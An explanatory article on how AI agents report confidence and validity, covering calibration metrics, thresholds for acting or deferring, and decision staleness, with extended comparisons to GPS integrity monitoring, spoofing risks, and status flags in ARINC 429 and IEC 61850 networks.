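# How AI Agents Signal Confidence and Validity to People and Other Agents

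## What an agent has to signal, and what the receiver does with it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by choosing and carrying out actions, such as looking up records, calling other programs, moving money or steering a machine. The people and programs that rely on an agent mostly see what it did or proposes to do, but little of the basis for it. Confidence and validity signals accompany the agent's output and give them some basis for deciding whether to rely on it, check it or do something else. The agent or component that issues a signal is the sender, and the person or agent that acts on it is the receiver. Navigation devices and industrial controllers have sent such signals for decades. Agents built on language models now need to send them too, because many act without a person approving each step.

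Suppose a shop's support agent is handling a complaint about a double charge. At 14:00 it reads the customer's account, finds two payments for one order and no refund, and decides to refund one payment. Before the money goes out, a receiver would want to know how likely the decision is to be right, since the agent may have mistaken two orders for one. The receiver would also want to know what the decision depends on, which here is the account as it stood at 14:00, the shop's refund policy, and the limit on what the agent may pay. Finally, the receiver would want to know whether the decision still holds. If a colleague refunds the customer by hand at 14:05, the agent's decision was right at 14:00, but carrying it out at 14:10 would refund the customer twice.

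Confidence is the sender's stated probability that an output or action is correct or will succeed. Conditions are the facts, inputs and operating limits a decision depends on. Validity is whether the decision may still be used, given its age and any change in its conditions.

High confidence does not guarantee validity. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that the substation supplying the restaurant's district will go out of service that evening. The choice and its evidence were sound at 13:05, but the outage invalidates the choice. The operator does not mention the restaurant, so only someone who knows that the dinner depends on the district, and the district on the substation, can tell that the announcement affects the dinner.

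Confidence and conditions also call for different responses. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compliance assistant asked whether a contractor's laptop purchase qualifies as an exception to a budget policy. The policy passages it retrieves cover employees and hardly mention contractors. A low confidence score on the draft answer would be accurate, but the reviewer wouldn't know why it was low. If the assistant warns that the contractor rules are missing, the reviewer can look them up.

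### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure is useful only if it relates to outcomes, through calibration or discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. When a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To compute it, one sorts the reports into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that proved right, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Zero is perfect. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both properties.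 It is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. A report of 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if the output is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three senders make the same 100 refund decisions, get 80 right, and report their confidence in each one. The flat sender reports 0.80 every time. The sorting sender reports 0.98 on 50 decisions, 49 of which are right, and 0.62 on the other 50, 31 of which are right. The inflated sender splits the decisions into the same two groups but reports 0.99 on the first and 0.96 on the second.

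| Sender | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0.80 throughout) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Sorting (0.98 or 0.62) | 0 | 0.128 | 0.78 |
| Inflated (0.99 or 0.96) | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.78 |

The flat sender is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good refunds from bad ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any constant forecast and describes Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score. It splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones (the resolution), and a term that depends only on the base rate. The flat and sorting senders' scores differ only in resolution, by about 0.032.

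Real signals can also be similar in calibration but differ in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals with ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are too close to rank. The pooled ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose. But a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. In a scenario in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model whose signal is well calibrated but discriminates poorly has to discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

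Miscalibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. A receiver with a record of past cases can learn to read the inflated sender's 0.96 as 0.62. Such a record doesn't help with the flat sender, because its reports are all alike. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw scores by one fitted constant, repaired the overall calibration of every version of one audited model.

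Neither property guarantees that a particular answer is correct. One system in the same audit gave 819 answers in Portuguese at a confidence of 0.97 or more, and six were wrong, compared with about 25 expected under perfect calibration at 0.97. The ECE figure also needs some caution, since Lin and colleagues point out that it changes with the number and width of the bins, sometimes enough to change which method scores better.

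### When the agent should act alone

Suppose that a human review costs H, a wrong refund costs L, and the reviewer is always right. If the agent acts alone with probability p of being right, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. A review costs H whatever p is. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × L < H, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − H/L

With a review cost of H = 20 and a loss of L = 400 from a wrong action, the threshold for acting is 0.95. If the agent reports 0.96 and such reports are right 96% of the time, acting costs 16 on average, less than review, so the agent should pay the refund. But if those reports are right only 70% of the time, acting costs 0.3 × 400 = 120 on average, and a receiver that follows the rule correctly loses an average of 100 more per case than it would with review.

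Under this rule, the flat sender's confidence never clears 0.95, so the receiver sends all 100 decisions to review, at a cost of 2,000. With the sorting sender, the receiver acts on 50 decisions and gets one wrong, which costs 400. Reviewing the other 50 costs 1,000, for a total of 1,400. The inflated sender's confidence always clears the threshold, so the receiver acts on all 100 decisions and gets 20 wrong, at a cost of 8,000. Discrimination therefore saved 600 compared with the flat sender, and the loss of calibration added 6,600 compared with the sorting sender.

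Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived a threshold probability for software that offers help unasked. His test system, LookOut, estimated from an email whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule to agents that turn clinical questions into database queries. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ, so the agent should deliver an answer only if p is at least λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 19, the threshold is 0.95, the same as the refund agent's. The rule is optimal only when the probabilities are calibrated, so the system calibrates p first.

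To establish that the reports are honest, a receiver needs many independent cases, even if none contains an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) calculates that it takes 59 independent cases in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. For an error rate of at most one in a thousand, it takes about 2,995. Cases that resemble each other, such as invoices from one supplier, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

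Reviewers also make mistakes, which lowers the confidence an agent needs to act alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived the general rule for a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the task unaided, and Lonkar reaches an equivalent one for document review. If the reviewer gets a share r of cases wrong, the threshold becomes 1 − r − H/L. A reviewer who errs in 2% of refunds lowers it from 0.95 to 0.93, and one who errs in 10% lowers it to 0.85. If the threshold is zero or below, review is never worthwhile. Bansal and colleagues generously assume that the person is equally accurate on every case and takes the stated confidence as a true probability.

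No single confidence threshold suits all of an agent's decisions. If a review carries a penalty of 20, the threshold is 0.5 when a mistake carries a penalty of 40 and 0.99 when it carries a penalty of 2,000. The penalty for using the reviewer's time matters just as much. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates its effect for a robot that has failed at a task and can either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 3 to 6 lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.59 to 0.24, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

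Refusing is also a decision that can be wrong. *CATWAY* (2026) treats a robot's options as execute, ask and refuse, which gives two thresholds with asking in between. In the refund example, if p is the probability that the customer is owed the money and wrongly refusing costs the shop 100, refusing costs 100p on average. The agent should refuse when p is below 0.20, pay when it is above 0.95, and send everything in between to review.

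### What waiting does to a decision

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but p falls while a refund waits in a queue. Merimi and colleagues model facts as changing at a constant rate λ, so the probability that a fact still holds at time τ after it was last verified is e^(−λτ). Suppose the refund's conditions have about a 1% chance of changing each minute (λ = 0.01). A decision that starts at p = 0.97 then falls below the 0.95 threshold after about two minutes. After ten minutes, p is 0.97 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.88, and acting on the decision costs about 49 on average, more than twice the price of review.

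Multiplying the two figures assumes that whether the conditions change is independent of whether the decision was right at the outset. That may be false, because busy accounts change faster and may also be harder to read. The agent's correct decisions would then be mostly on quiet accounts, and the product would be too low. The calculation also assumes that any change makes the decision invalid and that changes occur at a constant rate, although, as Merimi and colleagues concede, real facts change in bursts. *ERRAND* (2026), which models how an agent's stored knowledge goes stale, allows facts to change back, so the probability of staleness levels off in the long run.

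Decay should be counted from the moment the facts are read. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) argue this for approvals that a language model issues to an automated control system. They measure an approval's age from the observation behind it, so the age includes the time the model took to answer. If the support agent read the account three minutes before it finished deliberating, its 0.97 had already fallen to 0.94 when it issued the decision. Each additional fact that the decision depends on speeds up the decay, because the rates of independent facts add. With three such facts at 0.01 per minute each, the refund drops below the threshold in about 42 seconds.

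The crudest estimate of how long a decision stays valid assumes a constant rate of change. Shraga and colleagues divide the distance to the limit by the speed of recent movement. If the agent may pay refunds only while the shop's balance stays above 1,000, and the balance is 1,400 and has recently changed by 50 a minute, the approval is good for about eight minutes. In tests on five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were right when checked had become wrong eight simulator steps later. With the time limit, the range was 0 to 1.8%. A sudden jump can still make an approval wrong before it expires, and a gate can also lower its error rate simply by letting less through.

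### Deferral, handover and fallback

A receiver who decides not to rely on the agent can proceed in several ways, which differ in who acts next and how much time there is.

| | Who acts next | Time available | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Another party makes one decision, then the agent carries on | As long as the decision can wait | The refund waits for a supervisor's yes or no |
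| Handover | Another party takes over the running task | Limited, since the task goes on meanwhile | A colleague takes over the live chat with an angry customer |
| Fallback | The system itself, in a simpler or safer mode | Little or none | The payment records go offline and the agent only logs requests |

Deferral leaves a decision to another party better placed to make it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the usual sequence in software, in which the agent pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes. Only that action stops, so the agent can go on with other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how much work an agent should do before asking a person. Its agent searches for a missing requirement and can submit a question to a person with little time. In a worked case, the agent asks at once if the penalty for a question is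 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. After submitting the question, it keeps searching while the person is away, until five searches have failed.

Handover transfers an ongoing task and the information needed to continue it. A supervisor who approves a refund needs the evidence for that one decision, but a colleague who takes over the chat has to find out, while the customer waits, what the customer wants, what the agent has promised and what it has left unfinished.

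Fallback is a prearranged switch to simpler or safer behaviour when the normal behaviour can no longer be relied on. It does not need anyone to be available, so it suits cases where nobody could react in time. A Microsoft design pattern uses the term more broadly, for any switch at a set confidence threshold, whether to an older automated method or to a person. These cases are better kept apart because, among the common failures the pattern lists, some arise only when a person has to take over. A fallback can come too late to help, but in a handover the signal may also be unclear or easy to miss, and the person may not know how to take control or what to do next.

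### Choices in the design of a signal

A sender can report a number, a category such as "high" or "low", or a yes/no status flag. A flag is the easiest to act on, but whoever sets it has already applied a threshold based on someone's estimate of H and L. A flag that means "above 0.95" is right for a refund that costs 400 when it goes wrong, but useless to a receiver who stands to lose 2,000. A number lets each receiver set the threshold, so it suits a sender with many different receivers, but it must be calibrated across the whole range of their thresholds. If the receiver only wants to know which ten decisions to check first, a good ordering is enough, as Xia and colleagues note when they distinguish the uses of such signals.

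Any format for reporting confidence needs a way to show that the score is missing. Lonkar's rule is to treat a missing score as unavailable, never as zero. Zero would mean that the output is certainly wrong, and any default value would be a made-up measurement. It also helps to send the reason for the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but search or defer when a fact is missing, and a single number cannot distinguish the two cases.

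The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask it, but models tend to be overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares how models rate an answer presented as their own and an answer presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. These can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). A separate component can instead check the output or record how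 much of the needed evidence was found. This takes more resources and can introduce other errors, but the component is not judging its own answer. For the refund agent, this seems the better choice wherever a second program can compare the proposed payment with the account.

Finally, a sender can repeat its signal at fixed intervals or send it only when something changes. Repetition limits how old the receiver's information can get, and a missed signal serves as a warning. A lease, a permission that lapses at a set time unless renewed, works on this principle. For the refund at 0.97, the interval would have to be under two minutes, and each recheck uses resources. Sending only on change uses fewer resources and can get news to the receiver sooner, but silence can then mean either that nothing has changed or that the sender has failed.

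An agent that sends messages about changes also has to know which changes matter. Merimi and colleagues tested this with invented decisions and a stream of invented news. Models given perfect evidence at the start but no later news were right 36% to 50% of the time, exactly the share of decisions that never needed to change. In the set where the news often named something the chosen option depended on, rather than the option itself, models switched in at least 90% of cases once they received the decisive notice. Finding that notice was easier if the model had listed, when it made the decision, three to eight events that would upset the plan. A filter built on those lists delivered 92% of the decisive notices along with 20 misleading ones, while a filter built on all the background material delivered every decisive notice along with 89 misleading ones.

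After receiving misleading notices, which contained related news that should have changed nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of its sound decisions, while Qwen3-235B kept 41% and the small Ministral 8B kept 19%. The two weaker models dropped every decision when the reported disruption would end before the plan began. A change notice therefore has to state when the change starts and ends, and the receiver has to check those times against when it plans to act.

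## How satellite navigation bounds its own error

Aircraft have navigated by the Global Positioning System (GPS) with an automatic check on its errors since the mid-1990s (Blanch, 2012). The GPS receiver on board computes a position from satellite signals and how far off that position could be. It is the sender here, and the pilot and autopilot act on what it reports.

A position alone is not enough, because a GPS satellite can broadcast a wrong signal. Each satellite transmits the time and its own orbit, and the receiver works out its distance from the satellite using the signal's travel time. If the satellite's clock is off by a millionth of a second, the distance is off by about 300 metres. The displayed position shifts, with no other visible sign of the error. Ground control stations can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad transmission, according to *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*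 in the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots. An airliner covers about 1,800 kilometres in two hours.

### Checking the satellites against each other

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) detects such faults on board by comparing the satellites' signals with each other. This requires more satellites than calculating a position does.

For example, a train's position on a straight track is a single unknown, so one distance reading from a beacon fixes it. Suppose one beacon puts the train at 1,200 metres and another puts it at 1,290. If ordinary errors are only a few metres, at least one beacon must be faulty, but the readings don't show which. A third beacon gives 1,203 metres. Leaving out the 1,290 reading leaves two that differ by 3 metres, while leaving out either of the others leaves two that differ by about 90 metres. If only one beacon is faulty, it is the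 one that gave 1,290.

A GPS receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs three more measurements than the train at every stage.

| Satellites | What the GPS receiver can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Compute a position | Four measurements fix four unknowns, with none to spare |
| 5 | Detect a fault | The fifth measurement may disagree, but any four of the five fit some position perfectly |
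| 6 | Exclude the faulty satellite | Every group of five has a spare, and only the group without the faulty satellite agrees |

To run the test, the GPS receiver finds the position that best fits all the measurements. It calculates how far each satellite should be from that position and subtracts this from the measured distance. The differences, called residuals, are small when ordinary noise is the only error and larger when a satellite is faulty. The receiver combines them into one figure, usually from the sum of their squares, and raises an alert if the figure exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from the rate of false alarms allowed in aviation, one in 15,000. With five satellites, the threshold is about four standard deviations of the noise.

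With a sixth satellite, the GPS receiver can repeat the test leaving out each satellite in turn. It drops the satellite whose removal makes the remaining measurements agree, and it can still check the new position with the other five. Five satellites for detecting a fault and six for identifying the faulty satellite are minimums. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) says only that detection and identification are possible with those numbers, and the checks work poorly when the satellites are bunched together in the sky.

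The aircraft's barometric altimeter can replace one satellite if the pilot enters the current pressure setting. This lowers the minimum to four satellites for detection and five for exclusion. Entering an altitude taken from GPS would mean checking GPS against itself, and the FAA warns against it because GPS altitude has large errors that would invalidate the check.

RAIM can give the pilot two fault messages. One means there are too few satellites to run the test, so the position may be fine but its integrity is unknown. The other means the test has found an inconsistency. Lonkar makes the same distinction for document software with the rule that a missing score is never a score of zero. Hand-held GPS units and panel units made for visual flying give neither message, so the absence of a warning on them doesn't show that the position is reliable.

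### The protection level

A position that passes the test can still be wrong, because a small fault may stay under the threshold. The protection level is a distance that bounds the error such a fault could cause. The horizontal protection level is the radius of a circle around the computed position that should contain the true position.

Part of a satellite's fault appears in the residuals and part of it shifts the position, in proportions that depend on where the satellites are in the sky. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 metres. For the satellite that is hardest to check, suppose each metre in the residual figure goes with 5 metres of horizontal error. The threshold is 4 standard deviations, but noise can partly cancel a fault. For the test to catch a fault 999 times in 1,000, the fault has to exceed the threshold by another 3.1 standard deviations. In a simple version that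 leaves out the ordinary noise in the position itself, this gives:

protection level = 5 × (4 + 3.1) × 5 m ≈ 180 m

The tolerance of one miss in 1,000 follows from the integrity risk, the probability that the error exceeds what the operation can tolerate and no alert arrives in time. For en-route flight, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, limits this risk to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours. ICAO's standards also limit GPS satellite failures without warning to 10⁻⁵ per hour. *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a Philippine circular that reproduces the text, defines such a failure as a distance error of more than 4.42 times the accuracy bound that the satellite broadcasts, with no alert within 10 seconds. If the satellite limit applies to each one separately, five satellites together may fail at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 500 times the permitted integrity risk. A test that misses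 one fault in 1,000 reduces the rate of undetected failures to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the integrity limit.

A protection level keeps the probability fixed and varies the distance, whereas the support agent that reported 0.97 for a refund gave a probability that varied from case to case.

The protection level depends on the satellites' positions, the expected noise and the assumed faults, not on the measured residuals, so software can predict before take-off where and when RAIM will be unavailable. If it predicts a gap, the FAA requires the flight to use other approved equipment, take another route, leave later or cancel. An aircraft that flies on instruments with GPS alone must carry a backup means of navigation, but the crew has to monitor the backup actively only when RAIM is lost.

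### The alert limit

The alert limit is the largest error that an operation can tolerate without a warning. The GPS receiver may use the position for that operation only while:

protection level < alert limit

The limit shrinks as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. GPS receivers commonly apply a limit of 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near the airport and 0.3 on the approach. The FAA gives a lateral limit of 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) for an LNAV approach, which has only side-to-side guidance, and 40 metres for an LPV approach, which also guides the descent, sometimes to 200 feet above the runway.

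| Operation | Lateral alert limit | Protection level of 180 m | Protection level of 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNAV approach | 556 m | May use the position | May use the position |
| LPV approach | 40 m | May not use it | May use it if the vertical check also passes |

The vertical check works the same way, with a limit of 50 metres, or 35 metres for approaches that go below 250 feet.

If the protection level is 180 metres, the rule forbids the LPV approach even when the actual error is only 5 metres. The GPS receiver can't measure its actual error, so some accurate positions have to be rejected. The dangerous case is the reverse, when the protection level is 30 metres and the error is 60. A GPS receiver could avoid that by always reporting a protection level of 10 kilometres, but then no aircraft could use it for an approach, much as the flat sender's refund decisions all ended up in review.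 Satellite navigation is therefore also judged on availability, the share of time that the system meets the requirements. In 2012, according to Blanch, RAIM could provide a horizontal bound of one nautical mile worldwide with high availability, and 0.3 nautical miles with somewhat lower availability. Even the smaller bound is about 14 times the LPV limit.

### Warnings from the ground

To get under 40 metres, aircraft use augmentation systems, such as the American Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which add corrections and warnings to the satellite signals. WAAS has 38 reference stations at precisely surveyed points, according to the FAA. Since each station's location is known, a discrepancy in its measured distance to a satellite reveals an error in the signal. The stations send their data to three master stations, which compute corrections for the satellites' clocks and orbits and for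 the delay in the upper atmosphere. Uplink stations send a message with these corrections to geostationary satellites, which broadcast it on the GPS frequency. The message also includes error bounds for the corrections, which the GPS receiver uses to compute a much smaller protection level, and it can mark a satellite as unusable.

A warning has to arrive within the time to alert, the longest permitted delay after a dangerous error begins. ICAO allows five minutes en route, during which an airliner flies about 75 kilometres, usually far above any obstacle. For LPV approaches down to 200 feet, the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* gives a limit of six seconds, in which an aircraft at 140 knots covers about 430 metres. GPS's own alerts would be too slow for these approaches, because their time to alert is 10 seconds, according to Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the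 various constellation providers made to GNSS users*.

WAAS corrections also expire. WAAS renews the slow-changing ones about every two minutes, and they remain valid for up to six minutes, so a GPS receiver that loses the broadcast eventually stops using them. Without WAAS, the receiver relies on GPS alone and can be used only for the operations that GPS alone supports.

The equipment compares the distances for the pilot. When an approach is active, it displays the best service that the signal, the GPS receiver and the approach all support, with a label such as "LNAV/VNAV available". If vertical guidance fails during the descent, the crew may be able to continue to the higher minimum altitude of the LNAV approach. The display can show a category instead of the numerical protection level because the regulator has already fixed the threshold for each category. Other aircraft data carry status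 flags with a similar purpose.

### When the signals are false but agree

The protection level is valid only for the faults in its fault model. ICAO's performance requirements, for example, assume that the onboard GPS receiver has no failures of its own, according to CAAP (2020), the Philippine aviation authority's copy of the text. The simple form of RAIM above also assumes that only one satellite fails at a time.

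The second assumption is reasonable for accidental faults. Inside GNSS gives the probability that a satellite is faulty at a given moment as the fault rate multiplied by the average fault duration. Even if every fault lasted two hours, that probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per satellite. If faults are independent, the probability that at least two of five satellites are faulty at once is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability that all five are is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

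Spoofing makes all five wrong at once. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals. The FAA's *GPS Interference* points out that the civil signal carries no authentication, so nothing in it allows a GPS receiver to recognise the counterfeits. If the counterfeit signals give distances that all fit a point 5 kilometres away, the residuals stay small and RAIM raises no alert. The protection level can stay at 180 metres because it does not depend on the actual error. The GPS receiver would then accept the false position for an LNAV approach with a limit of 556 metres.

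Jamming drowns the real signals in noise. The GPS receiver loses satellites until it can no longer check its position or compute one. The crew loses the service and usually notices, but the guarantee still holds. In a briefing, FAA (2015) expected interference to reduce the availability of certified equipment but not its integrity, and warned that spoofing could produce a wrong position with no flag. It called RAIM "only partially effective" against spoofing. RAIM has some effect because many attacks are incomplete. According to *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual from the GPS receiver maker Garmin, a spoofer that captures only part of the receiver produces effects much like jamming. If it captures the whole receiver and escapes detection, the guidance can be misleading for as long as the false signals last.

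Jamming probably caused a GPS disruption over the Netherlands in November 2026. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that about fifty aircraft had GPS trouble for about twenty minutes. Seven of them, bound for Schiphol, reported it to air traffic control and landed safely using other systems.

Such losses have become common. The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. (GNSS, or global navigation satellite system, is the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.) AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* reports a 220% increase in the number of events from 2021 to 2024, which also reflects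 growth in the number of flights recorded. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day.

None of these figures shows how often the guarantee itself fails. IATA counts lost signals, so it misses successful spoofing, which leaves the GPS receiver with a signal. In February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looks for spoofing in the positions that aircraft broadcast. A jump implying an impossible speed may indicate spoofing, but a slow, smooth deception would not produce one. For the week to 25 November, EASA (2026) listed 43 affected regions of airspace and marked six of them for spoofing.

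### How a false position spreads

GPS also supplies other systems on the aircraft, including some that pilots might use to check it. In a 2015 briefing, the FAA listed ground proximity warnings among the systems that reduce the danger from spoofing, but cautioned that operators might not know all the systems that depend on GPS. A modern terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can set off a "pull up" alarm at a safe altitude. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, says that some of these alarms led to steep climbs that the crew had not coordinated with air traffic control. Terrain alarms also take priority over alerts about other aircraft. Hunt quotes the president of the international pilots' federation, who fears that crews are getting used to false alarms and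 may lose trust in the system.

The effects can outlast the interference. EASA warns that a misleading position may appear after the aircraft has left the affected area, for instance during the approach. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that GPS receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover.

Augmentation doesn't solve the problem either, and EASA includes augmented systems in its warning. Attackers can also target the corrections. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* explains that an attacker who forges the correction message needs to imitate only one satellite and doesn't have to overpower an existing signal. The forged message can introduce large errors into the position.

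It is unclear whether interference has contributed to a fatal accident in the United States. A King Air C90 crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026 while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the preliminary investigation report does not establish whether or how much the jamming contributed.

### What regulators advise

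No specific cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and EASA considers interference impossible to predict under present conditions. The measures in its bulletin rely mainly on evidence from outside the satellite system. EASA advises crews near affected areas to compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and the GPS time with an independent clock. Before a flight into such an area, airlines should check that any system replacing a broken one does not itself rely on satellite navigation. EASA also advises countries to keep their radio beacons and instrument landing systems in service.

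The FAA advises operators to plan before departure for extra fuel and a conventional approach at the destination. Its interference guide, revised in March 2026, lists time shifts, conflicting positions and false terrain warnings as signs of interference, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*.

Each independent source has limits. An inertial unit calculates position from the aircraft's own motion and needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time. Many aircraft blend its output with GPS, and EASA lists deviations in the blended position among the symptoms of spoofing. According to the FAA's manual, air traffic control may be the only party able to notice that an aircraft is off course. But the controller needs radar or another independent source to notice this, because the position an aircraft broadcasts also comes from GPS.

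EASA's bulletin also standardises how controllers pass on warnings. A controller can report satellite navigation as unreliable within a given radius of a named place and between two altitudes. If the disruption is planned, the controller can also say which operation is unavailable and when the disruption starts and ends. The crew can compare these limits with its route and choose a ground-based approach before starting the descent.

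## Status flags and deadlines in aircraft and industrial networks

An airliner's autopilot, displays and flight control computers need speeds, altitudes and angles many times a second, supplied by the GPS receiver and many other units. Power stations and factories work in much the same way. Engineers call these real-time systems because a correct value that arrives too late counts as a failure.

The computers do not have time to query each other about doubtful values. Suppose a controller runs every 10 milliseconds (ms) and uses 30 readings from other devices. If each query and reply takes 1 ms, checking all 30 readings in turn takes 30 ms, three times as long as the controller has. A failed device might not reply at all. The sender therefore has to include a status flag with each value to show whether it is doubtful.

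To detect a missing message, the receiver has to know when the next one is due and treat silence as a warning, because a flag can't show that a message never arrived. Some devices send a heartbeat, a message at fixed intervals that shows only that the sender is still working. Of the four standards below, ARINC 429 relies mainly on flags and DDS mainly on timing, while IEC 61850 and OPC UA use both.

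### ARINC 429: two bits in an aircraft data word

ARINC 429 governs the data links between electronic units on most airliners. One unit sends and up to 20 others listen, with no way to reply on the same wires. Each message is a word of 32 bits. Eight of them form a label that identifies the quantity, such as airspeed, and 19 hold the data. Two more form the sign/status matrix (SSM), which is the status flag. For a binary number, the sending unit can choose among four codes:

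| SSM code | Meaning | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Normal operation | Use the value |
| 01 | No computed data | Treat the value as unavailable |
| 10 | Functional test | Ignore the value as a measurement |
| 00 | Failure warning | Reject the value and use another source if there is one |

"No computed data" means that the unit works but has no valid data to report. An airspeed computer sends this code when the aircraft is parked, because the airflow is too weak to measure. Without a separate code for this state, the crew would get a failure warning every time the aircraft was parked at a gate.

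The same two bits mean different things in other kinds of word. In a word of yes/no bits, 00 means normal operation and 11 means a failure. In a word of decimal digits, 00 and 11 are the plus and minus signs, which leaves no code for a failure. The sender therefore has to stop sending the word to signal a failure.

The receiver must therefore know how each sender codes each label. The *Component Maintenance Manual* for a cockpit voice recorder describes a status word of yes/no bits in which a sign/status matrix (SSM) value of 11 means normal operation. A receiver that applied the usual coding for such words would treat a working recorder as broken. The manual also lists the SSM codes for "no computed data" and "failure warning" as unused. If the recorder stops recording sound, it reports this in one of the data bits, so a receiver that checked only the SSM would miss the failure.

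An ARINC 429 word has no timestamp. The sender repeats each word at a set rate, and the receiver can judge a value's age only by the time since the last word arrived. If a faulty unit keeps repeating an old value at the right rate, the value looks current.

### IEC 61850: reasons for doubt in a substation

IEC 61850 is the international standard for communication in electrical substations, where a protection device may have only tens of milliseconds to cut off a short circuit. The standard (IEC, 2020) attaches a quality record to each value. The record first gives the value's validity, which the sending device sets to good, questionable or invalid, and then gives the reasons for any doubt as a set of yes/no flags. UCAIug's *CIM Issues #6736*, from a users' group issue list for the standard, names eight of these flags: overflow, out of range, bad reference, oscillatory, failure, old data,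 inconsistent and inaccurate.

For some of these reasons, the sender can choose which flag to set. Suppose a device can store readings up to 65,535, but its expected maximum is 40,000. A reading of 41,000 is out of range, and IEC lets the device mark it either questionable or invalid. Devices from different makers can therefore send the same reading with different flags.

The oscillatory mark covers an on/off signal that flips back and forth, for example because of a loose contact, and could flood the network with messages. When the device detects the flipping, it sets the mark, suppresses a preset number of changes and labels the value questionable. If the signal is still flipping after that, the device holds the value it had when the mark was set and labels it invalid until the flipping stops.

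The old-data mark means no update came within a set interval, so the value may have changed since. An operator can also freeze a value, for instance before switching off an input's power supply. The device then sets both the old-data mark and a mark for operator blocking, and an operator has to clear the block. Other marks identify values that come from a test and values that somebody has substituted for measured ones.

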